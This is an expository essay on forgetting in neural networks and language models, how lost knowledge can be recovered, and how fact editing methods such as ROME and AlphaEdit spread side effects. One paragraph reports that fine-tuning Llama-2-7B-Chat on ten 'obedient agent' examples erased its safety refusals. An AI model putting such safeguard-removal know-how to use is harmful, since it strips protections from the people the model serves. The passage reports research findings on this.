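Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, had already described a test that doesn't show the network the answers it is tested on. Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and it learned 100 random associations between strings of ten 0s and 1s. Training it on five new associations damaged, or "blurred", the old ones. They then retrained it on only some of the original hundred and checked whether the rest also recovered.

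Early in retraining, the unrehearsed associations improved almost as much as the rehearsed ones, even when only ten were rehearsed and ninety were left out. Because the associations were random, the ten contained no information about the ninety, so information about the ninety must still have been in the weights.

Hinton and Plaut gave each connection two weights, a slow one for long-term knowledge and a fast one that decays towards zero. The fast weights could temporarily cancel the damage from new learning, and the new associations returned when the fast weights decayed. But Hinton and Plaut's analysis of how the old knowledge is restored applies equally to a network with one weight per connection.

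A single-layer network is enough to explain the effect. Suppose it has learned two items whose keys have length 1 and overlap *c*, and random noise then disturbs the weights equally in every direction. Retraining on item 1 removes the noise along item 1's key, which on average leaves item 2 with 1 − *c*² of its squared error. With an overlap of 0.6, as in the two-weight network that forgot item 1, relearning one item would remove 36% of the expected squared error on the other. The benefit depends on the square of the overlap, so it is positive on average even if the overlap is negative.

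Two random strings of 0s and 1s, scaled to length 1, overlap by about 0.5, since about half the inputs are on in each. Rehearsing one item therefore initially improves another by about 0.25 times as much as training on it directly would. If the network rehearses 50 items out of 100, each item left out gains 50 × 0.25, while each rehearsed item gains 1 + 49 × 0.25. The ratio of the first gain to the second is 0.94, which Hinton and Plaut found agreed well with simulations of networks without hidden units. The same formula gives 0.77 for ten rehearsed items. The transfer shrinks as retraining continues.

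If every item had its own weights, rehearsing ten items would not help restore the other ninety. The restoration is therefore better evidence of sharing than savings are, although some of it may have come from the biases of the output units, which all items use however they are stored. A failure to restore the other items would have been much weaker evidence against sharing, because two items with orthogonal keys can use all the same weights and rehearsing one still has no effect on the other.

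### How much do language models lose?

Further training damages today's language models too, though usually less than it damaged the networks of 1989. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested nearly thirty combinations of model and training on 12 public sets of multiple-choice questions. They argue that average scores hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one US president and learns about another keeps the same average. They therefore counted the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards.

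Some of these changes come from guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among *k* options, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by luck is

(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

For a model that scores 60% both times on four-option questions, this is 5.3% of all questions. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from the observed share.

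Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with sharper forgetting in the Culture and Knowledge categories. Performance in mathematics improved. In base models that developers had trained to reason step by step, forgetting was again mostly low, but it was moderate for Knowledge and large for Culture. The Culture result is based on only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films. Continued training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting in every category, and larger models usually forgot less. The worst cases included models trained heavily on reasoning about code.

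Some of these losses had little to do with missing facts. One kind of model specialized for code would answer a question about a US president and then continue writing code, which made its answer hard to extract. It seemed to forget much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. Other models gave a number where the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test fails to elicit it.

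Teaching a model one fact after another can be far more destructive. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They used LoRA, merging each correction into the weights before starting on the next fact. When they taught every fact by repeating a single statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46%.

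To find out why, they taught the model one fact and then ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. Afterwards, the model could answer about 8% of questions about the first fact if the later facts came as repeated statements, and about 46% if they came with varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. So the later updates mattered most, but repetition also moved the weights further, which may explain part of the gap.

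O'Neill and colleagues also tried the O-LoRA penalty. It cut the overlap between successive corrections by more than half, from an already small 0.0076 to 0.0029, but the model did little better on questions that required it to use the old facts (46.7% against 44.4%). This may be because two updates can be orthogonal to each other and still overlap with the activity that an old question produces.

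The model retained traces of facts it could no longer use. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a statement of each fact, which measures how readily the model would produce that wording. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned through repetition, but a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. Of its 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later.

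They call this evidence indirect because they did not show that the facts could be recovered. The later training also consisted of factual statements about invented things, so it may have kept the model's probability for such wording high in general. The model had also deteriorated more broadly. Even with varied examples, its score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81% to 62%.

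### Bringing old facts back

The idea that fine-tuning can hide an ability without destroying it predates these experiments. O'Neill and colleagues describe a proposal by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task a prompt calls for. The model then tends to treat a prompt for an old task as if it were for the new one, and the lost behaviour can return when the prompt looks less like the fine-tuning data.

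Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this phenomenon "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. A model performs worse on old material, but the material is still in the weights and further work can recover it. The researchers trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with six facts about each. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

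They then took copies of the model from different points in training, briefly retrained each copy on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. After this retraining, accuracy was still nearly 100% for the copy taken 150 steps into training and 96% for the copy taken at the end. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so retraining on one half of the questions could not have taught the model the answers to the other half. Hinton and Plaut used the same reasoning in their experiment with random associations.

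Zheng and colleagues report a similar reversal in safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent lowered its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusing harmful requests raised the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence about stored facts, because refusing is one general behavior, and ten examples may be enough to teach it again.

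"Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" attributes the loss to changes in how the model applies its knowledge to a task, especially changes in its lowest layers. Freezing those layers during later training raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, while the other methods tested that stored no old data reached at most 22%. Even 44% is well below the 96% that retraining recovered.

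### Collapse, recovery and erosion

In all these experiments, old facts came back only after training on old material or something like it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case in which old facts partly came back while the model trained only on new ones.

Palit and colleagues again used invented biographies, this time with a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the sentences in the biographies followed shared templates. The researchers randomly split the possible values of each attribute into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. After the model had learned both groups perfectly, they trained it only on 500 new people.

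If the new people's values came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. If they came only from B's half, recall of B held up fairly well, but recall of A dropped sharply early in the new training, recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. In a standard transformer, recall of A fell from 100% to 53% by step 30, rose back to 93%, and later fell gradually to 75%.

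Recall of A fell further, to 12%, in a simplified transformer without the usual feedforward layers. But for 86% of A's facts, the model still ranked the correct value above every other value in A's half. For example, it might answer a question about a birthplace with a city from B's half, but it usually ranked the correct city above A's other cities.

Changing the learning rate and the number of examples per step moved this low point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts when recall of A began to recover. The recovery therefore seemed to depend on learning the new facts rather than on the amount of training. The percentage is not fixed, because with fewer new people the model had learned a larger share of the new facts by the low point.

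### A small memory that does the same

Palit and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a much simpler model, which stores facts as pairs of keys and values. The key for fact *i* is

**k**ᵢ = √α **μ** + √(1 − α) **e**ᵢ

Every key contains the same pattern **μ**, which in the biographies corresponds to the wording that all sentences about an attribute share. The pattern **e**ᵢ is random and different for each fact. Both patterns have length 1. Since random patterns with many entries are nearly orthogonal, any two keys overlap by about α.

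One layer of weights turns the key into a hidden pattern, a normalization step rescales that pattern to a fixed length, and a second layer scores the possible answers. As in the one-step formula for interference, training on a new fact moves every other fact's hidden pattern in proportion to their overlap. Here that overlap is nearly the same for all of them. A small step at learning rate η therefore moves every old hidden pattern by about

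−ηα × (the average error of the new facts, measured at the hidden layer)

Palit and colleagues call this the common shift. At the start, the model spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves of the answers, although all the correct answers are in B's half. The errors therefore all push the model towards B's half. This push also affects every old question, so the model ranks answers from B's half above the correct answers for A. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes largely cancel out.

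In simulations with 128 facts in each group and α at 0.5, recall of A fell to 17%, but the right answer still ranked first within A's half for 93% of its facts. When Palit and colleagues removed only the part of the weight change that acted on **μ**, recall of A returned to 100%.

The recovery depends on normalization. Suppose the part of a hidden pattern that identifies a fact has length 1, and a shift of length 3 develops at right angles to it. The whole pattern then has length 3.2, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to 0.3. At first this helps the new training, because the identifying parts for the new facts still strongly favor wrong answers. Once they favor the right ones, the shift hinders training, so training reduces it. The old facts share the same shift, so it shrinks for them too, and their identifying parts become larger after rescaling.

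With *s* for the length of the shift and σ for the length of the identifying part, Palit and colleagues derive its rate of growth:

d*s*/d*t* = α√*d* × σ(σγₛₕ − *s*γᵢₙ) ÷ (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here *d* is the number of hidden units, γₛₕ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γᵢₙ measures the same for the identifying parts. Soon after training starts, γₛₕ is close to zero because the model has already moved its predictions to the correct half. The shift then grows while γᵢₙ is negative and shrinks once γᵢₙ becomes positive. Without normalization, the rate is αγₛₕ, so nothing reverses the shift and the model never recovers A's facts.

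Erosion has a separate cause. The random parts of the keys are only nearly orthogonal, so each new fact also moves each old one by a small amount that differs between old facts. These movements accumulate, and normalization doesn't undo them. When the model gave a wrong answer for one of A's facts, it chose the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. After about 1,000 steps, the model recalled 55% of A. Removing the shared part of the change raised this to 91%, so the shared part can't explain the remaining 9% loss.

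Preventing the shift throughout training eliminated the collapse but not the erosion. After 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45% of A's facts with this intervention and 51% without it.

Palit and colleagues also tried rehearsing only some old items, as Hinton and Plaut had. Rehearsing 16 of A's 128 facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Rehearsal mostly countered the shift that all the facts shared. The same effect probably explains much of Hinton and Plaut's result, since strings of 0s and 1s also have a large component in common. Hinton and Plaut calculated that transfer between two random items becomes small in large networks if the inputs average zero, which removes that component.

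### Removing one direction from each update

A model trained on ordinary text doesn't have such tidy keys. To see whether a similar shift occurs in one, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 old facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. In some runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, nationalities and languages, and in others they were about real products whose manufacturers the model couldn't name. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

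At several points in training, they subtracted the original weights from the current ones to get the update to each matrix. They used singular value decomposition to find the strongest pair of input and output directions in each update, which typically accounted for about 15% of the update's squared size. They removed that pair from each of the 112 matrices in the transformer's layers, tested the edited model, and restored the weights before continuing training.

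| New facts (results from Palit and colleagues) | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size did not affect recall of the old facts. Removing the right direction did make the model lose some of its new knowledge. To check whether the edit had simply undone some of the training, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with the unedited model at the earlier point in training when it knew equally many new facts. In the run with real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model recalled 73%.

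With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered during ordinary training, but with real products it kept declining. Palit and colleagues suggest this is because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so training does not remove it. On this account, a regularity that makes the new facts easier to learn also keeps the old ones hidden. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the results come from a single small model.

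### Repairing a model afterwards

If fine-tuning leaves much of the old knowledge in place, it should be possible to repair a model without repeating its training. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) do this by comparing the fine-tuned weights with the originals. They split each update into directions, as Palit and colleagues do, but they keep the strong directions and discard the weak ones. In a square matrix, they keep a direction if its strength is more than about 2.9 times the median. They reason that the strong directions carry the new task, while the weak ones are mostly noise that built up during training.

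They fine-tuned two models with 3 to 4 billion weights on seven tasks each and tested the results on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three points. The repair reversed 80.9% of this damage on average and kept 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. It also kept 73.1% of the gains that fine-tuning had produced on other benchmarks.

It's odd that deleting either the strongest direction or the weakest ones can restore old abilities. Perhaps strong and weak directions both do harm, and the two experiments were sensitive to different kinds of harm. Palit and colleagues taught facts whose answers all lay in one region, which should produce a strong common shift. They also found that the strongest direction in their small transformers matched this shift less and less as training continued. Abro and Tahir repaired finished models that had learned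 more varied tasks, so accumulated weak changes may have mattered more.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small network that corrects the model's output. A second network generates this attachment from how fine-tuning changed the model's activity on 150 general prompts. In the main test, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score in their new domains. However, the system learns to make repairs from labelled general examples, so the attachment may itself supply some of the missing ability. The result is therefore weak evidence that the ability had survived in the fine-tuned weights.

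Abro and Tahir's repair has a related limitation because it uses the original weights. Subtracting the entire update would restore every old answer, even if fine-tuning had erased the facts. Palit and colleagues' edit also uses the original weights, but it removes only one direction from each matrix, and removing a random direction doesn't work. The partial recovery during ordinary training avoids this problem, since it used neither the old weights nor the old facts.

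### Loss of access, erasure and shared storage

A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish knowledge the model can no longer access from knowledge that has been erased. After 80 steps of fine-tuning on invented people, OLMo's recall of old facts had dropped by 59 percentage points, and removing one direction from each matrix restored 49 of those points. Most of the drop was a loss of access, although judging by the score alone, the model seemed to have forgotten more than two thirds of what it knew. Masip and colleagues make a similar distinction for features, between those that lose capacity and those whose readout no longer fits them.

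Loss of access is poor evidence for superposed storage. A network could give every fact its own weights but send all its answers through one output layer. New training could then bias that layer towards a certain group of answers, and every old fact with an answer outside the group would seem to vanish at once. A sudden collapse therefore shows that the facts share something between the question and the answer, but not necessarily the weights that store them. In Palit and colleagues' simplified transformer, restoring the weights that write content into the network's running activity removed 84% of the common shift. This suggests that the sharing there did involve storage, but they could not have learned it from the collapse without examining the weights.

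The same confusion may apply to the early networks. They had no normalization, so a common shift could have remained until someone retrained them on the old problems. McCloskey and Cohen's network scored zero on the ones addition problems, but it may still have retained some knowledge of them, as the savings in relearning suggest.

Erosion is more informative because it depends on how particular facts are related. If each fact had its own weights, learning about one person would not gradually push the answer about another towards the first person's. In superposed storage, this should happen whenever the two facts' keys overlap, and the damage should be greatest where they overlap most. Palit and colleagues found signs of this in their small memory model, where wrong answers tended to come from the new fact with the most similar key. They reported no such test for OLMo, so the slow loss that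 remained after the edit could reflect overlap between individual facts or more general damage to the model.

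## What else changes when a single fact is edited?

Model editing makes one calculated change to a trained model's weights to alter one or a few facts. An ideal edit would change only the chosen fact and everything that follows from it. Editing is a cleaner test of shared storage than fine-tuning because the editor knows exactly which weights changed and by how much.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

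*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from which most current editing methods descend. One of the paper's examples edits a model to place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris.

Meng and colleagues first used a procedure called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. A transformer has attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at a single point. On average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage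 points, and restoring one middle layer's activity at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers seemed to cause most of this recovery.

ROME therefore edits a middle feed-forward layer, which it treats as the kind of linear memory that Kohonen and Anderson described. The layer has two weight matrices. One turns the incoming activity into a key, and the other, W, turns the key into a value. ROME changes only W, in three steps:

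1. Find the key, **k**ₑ. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, and average the keys at the name's last token.
2. Find the value, **v**ₑ. Search for an output at that token that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search penalizes changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
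3. Change W so that **k**ₑ retrieves **v**ₑ:

Ŵ = W + **Λ**(C⁻¹**k**ₑ)ᵀ, where **Λ** = (**v**ₑ − W**k**ₑ) ÷ (**k**ₑᵀC⁻¹**k**ₑ)

The vector **Λ** is the error in the layer's current output, scaled so that the new output is exactly right. Without C, the update would be one step of the delta rule, which disturbs other items in proportion to their overlap with the new key. C is the sum of **kk**ᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the update in the most heavily used directions.

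The two-weight network that forgot item 1 illustrates this. Its old key was (1, 0) and its new key was (0.6, 0.8), so the delta rule also applied 60% of the new item's correction to the old item. Suppose C is diagonal, with entries 9 and 1. Then C⁻¹**k**ₑ is (0.067, 0.8), and only about 10% of the correction is applied to the old item.

### When another fact has to move

The same formula gives the side effects. An edit shifts the layer's output for any other fact *j* by

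p(**k**ₑ, **k**ⱼ) × (**v**ₑ − W**k**ₑ), where p(**k**ₑ, **k**ⱼ) = (**k**ₑᵀC⁻¹**k**ⱼ) ÷ (**k**ₑᵀC⁻¹**k**ₑ)

The coefficient p measures the overlap between the two keys, corrected for how common each direction is in text. ROME leaves the layer's output for fact *j* unchanged only if p is zero. If the two keys are identical, p is 1, and no editing formula could change one fact's output without changing the other's, because a matrix gives the same output for the same key.

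Identical keys are common because ROME takes its key from the subject's name. These models process text from left to right, so when a sentence opens with "The Space Needle", the activity at the end of the name can't depend on whether the sentence goes on to mention the tower's city, height or architect. All these facts therefore share one key in that layer, and an edit to one changes the value for all of them. The model can recall the others only if the new value still contains the information that later layers need to produce them.

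### Implied facts that don't change

To test whether an edit carries over to the facts it implies, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits. It covers ripple effects, the changes in other answers that follow an edit, with six types of test. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

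| Test | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has a sibling called Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has a sibling called Nicholas |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
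| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had successfully changed the target fact, and only questions that depended on facts the model knew before the edit. Even so, the three editing methods they tested averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. The edits carried over to the subject's other names at least 86.8% of the time. On GPT-2, however, ROME scored only 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of compositionality.

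It also scored 37.6% on relation specificity, so the model got most of the other facts about the subject wrong, even though it had known them before the edit and they should have stayed the same. Shared keys would explain why editing who Prince's siblings are can damage the model's answer about his mother.

Edited models got the implications of an edit wrong more often when the subject was famous. On GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a well-known subject affects more facts.

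The models could often work out the implications when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. So the model had much of the knowledge and reasoning ability it needed, but ROME's change to the weights didn't get the model to use them.

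In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model gave its original answer in only 20.5% of cases. It declined to answer in 45% and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. The sample probably understates how often implied facts stayed unchanged, because it seems to include tests where the original answer was correct, so repeating it wouldn't count as a failure.

Papers differ on which implications are hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. The hardest category may depend on the editing method. On GPT-2, MEND, which trains a second network to make the edits, scored 39.1% on logical generalization, higher than ROME, but only 17.0% and 13.6% on the two kinds of compositionality.

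Recent tests still find both kinds of failure. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes edits to two newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, as a comparison. The edited models retained between 41% and 65% of the subject's other facts. These percentages come from different sets of edits, some as small as 18, so they can't be used to rank the models.

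### Unrelated facts that do change

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the coefficient p from ROME's formula and measured it for every pairing of 128 subjects in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and GPT-J families. In every layer of every model, some pairs had nonzero overlap. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Within a family, larger models had values clustered more tightly around zero, and later layers generally had more overlap than earlier ones.

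Some large overlaps recurred across models. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and it reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French. In GPT-J, p was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

Hu and colleagues take these overlaps as a sign that the two subjects are closely related, but spelling may be a simpler explanation. GPT-J's feed-forward layers run in parallel with its attention layers, so in the first layer a token's key depends only on that token. The two surnames end in the same letters and the two product names in the same digit, so each pair probably shares its last token, and therefore its key. The interference would still be real, but it would come from how the tokenizer splits names and have little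 to do with the knowledge stored in the model about Russians or operating systems.

They conclude that overlap between keys is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, and that it makes an edit without side effects impossible. This is too strong for any particular set of facts. In a linear memory, a harmless edit is possible even when keys overlap, as long as they are linearly independent. Keys in these models have thousands of entries, so 128 of them can easily be independent. A nonzero p shows that ROME's update, which has to protect everything in a large sample of text at once, will disturb the other fact, but an update designed to protect only the other 127 facts might not.

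The peak around zero may come from the correction by C, which removes the correlations that keys have on average. Hu and colleagues interpret the peak as a sign that models tend to store facts in orthogonal directions, but the uncorrected keys showed no such tendency.

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used gradients instead of keys. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts, which is the inner product from the one-step formula with both gradients scaled to length 1. For related facts that an edit should also change, GradSim predicted how well the edit changed them, with a correlation as high as 0.85.

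Gradient similarity (GradSim) also helps explain some strange mistakes. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. When Qin and colleagues asked what language he speaks, the model was again liable to answer "Syria", although the edit implies Arabic. The gradient for the edited fact was closer to the gradient for the wrong answer than to that for the right one. In a model that handles Chinese and English, GradSim between the two languages was near zero, and edits in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

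For facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation. This is surprising because the one-step formula applies to both wanted and unwanted changes. The reason may be that they measured whether the right answer became more or less likely, and a disturbance can do either. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the change in either direction, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact. GradSim's correlation with that size ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 across three models and five editors.

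Baser and colleagues' own measure did better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. It compares the model's activity at the last token of each subject's name, in one of the layers that causal tracing picks out. This is close to comparing the keys, so the result is roughly what the formula for p would predict, even for facts from unrelated subjects. But they chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, which may make the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs.

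The editing method also affects how far the damage spreads. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of unlearning, which means trying to remove knowledge from a model, in this case about dangerous biology. They used about 353,000 questions at varying distances from the target topics. All eight methods did the most damage near the target and less as the distance grew, but each had its own pattern, which was nearly identical across different models. This suggests that the spread depends partly on the method and doesn't directly show how the model stores its knowledge.

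### Damage over thousands of edits

Each edit adds to the shift in every other fact, so small overlaps can add up. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 from CounterFact, a collection of false rewrites of true facts. After all 2,000, only 64% of ROME's edits had succeeded. Specificity, which tests facts about similar subjects, such as Marseille's country after an edit to Paris's, had fallen from 89.5% to 49.4%.

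AlphaEdit tries to prevent this by projection, much as Saha, Garg and Roy did for whole tasks. It finds the directions along which the keys of 100,000 sampled Wikipedia facts have almost no component, and restricts each update to those directions. Another term in the calculation protects earlier edits.

With this projection, 98.9% of the 2,000 edits succeeded and specificity fell only to 67.9%. That is still a considerable loss for a method with a proof that it preserves existing knowledge. The proof applies to the sampled keys and to directions they don't use at all, but the method also treats lightly used directions as free. The update may also overlap with the key of a similar subject outside the sample.

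Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", reproduced the success rates at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000:

| AlphaEdit's success rate on CounterFact (Suresh and Hariharan) | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
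| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

An edit counts as successful here if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model that favored neither would score about 50%. By 5,000 edits, all four models had fallen to that level. Llama 3 8B also lost general knowledge, and its score on a broad exam fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the end. Steadily accumulating damage does not easily explain GPT-J's recovery, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

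AlphaEdit also worked badly from the start on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, with success rates below 50%. Gemma 2 rescales each feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the rest of the activity, which may break the method's assumption that changing the weights has a proportional effect. On Qwen2.5, 99.8% of the edits succeeded, and specificity fell only from 84% to 80%.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every method it tested on Llama 3.1 8B eventually declined over a long series of edits. Even a single edit could do harm. In one comparison, ROME lowered the model's score on facts that should not change from 56.7 to 23.4, and AlphaEdit lowered it to 40.6.

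However, whether facts are edited in steps or jointly seems to matter more than how many are edited. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), editing Llama 3 8B one step at a time had broken down by 10,000 edits, while calculating all 10,000 jointly still worked. The paper also gives a step-by-step method whose weights after each step exactly match those a joint calculation would have produced. Joint editing resembles McCloskey and Cohen's concurrent control. The layers had room for all the new facts, so the failure of ordinary step-by-step editing doesn't show that the facts were incompatible.

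### What counts as a successful edit?

Many of these scores depend on lenient tests. An edit can count as a success on CounterFact if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it never produces the new answer. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models with success rates around 99% produced incoherent text. They traced part of the problem to the code that generates the text, but the edited models were still incoherent after they replaced it. They couldn't tell whether the editing or another fault in the code was the cause.

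Another common shortcut is teacher forcing, where the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer and the model predicts only the next one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method did worse when the model had to generate the whole answer itself, and that the weaker methods' performance dropped the most.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on questions that reversed the meaning of the edit, such as a negated question after a positive edit. A model that had learned the new fact should not answer such a question with the edit's target. The results suggested that most of the apparent success of editing came from shortcuts. In the DiCaprio example, the edit may do little more than make "Syria" likely after any mention of the actor. That would be enough to pass a test with a reworded question, and it could also look like a wanted ripple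 effect whenever the implied answer happens to be the edit's target.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit, and they treated ROME's success as support for the idea that those layers store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to individual facts work better at layers where the tracing effect is stronger. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers.

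The tracing results had almost no relationship to editing success. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

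Hase and colleagues then tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They tested only short factual prompts on two models, neither larger than 6 billion weights.

They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds its output to the network's running activity, so a strong enough output from one layer can override the others. On this account, an edit can work without replacing the stored fact, which may remain in other layers and could still supply the old answer to questions that don't trigger the override.

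Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given place in a model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could change the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

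### Two failures that pull in opposite directions

The same edit can disturb an unrelated fact and fail to update one that follows logically. For example, changing DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria makes the model answer a question about language with "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The first failure would naturally suggest that the model stores the facts together, and the second that it stores them too separately.

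The two findings are compatible because an edit spreads through overlap between patterns of activity, and that overlap needn't match the logical relations between statements. A statement and its negation contain nearly the same words, so their patterns overlap heavily even though they need opposite answers. A fact and its reverse can have quite different keys. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits.

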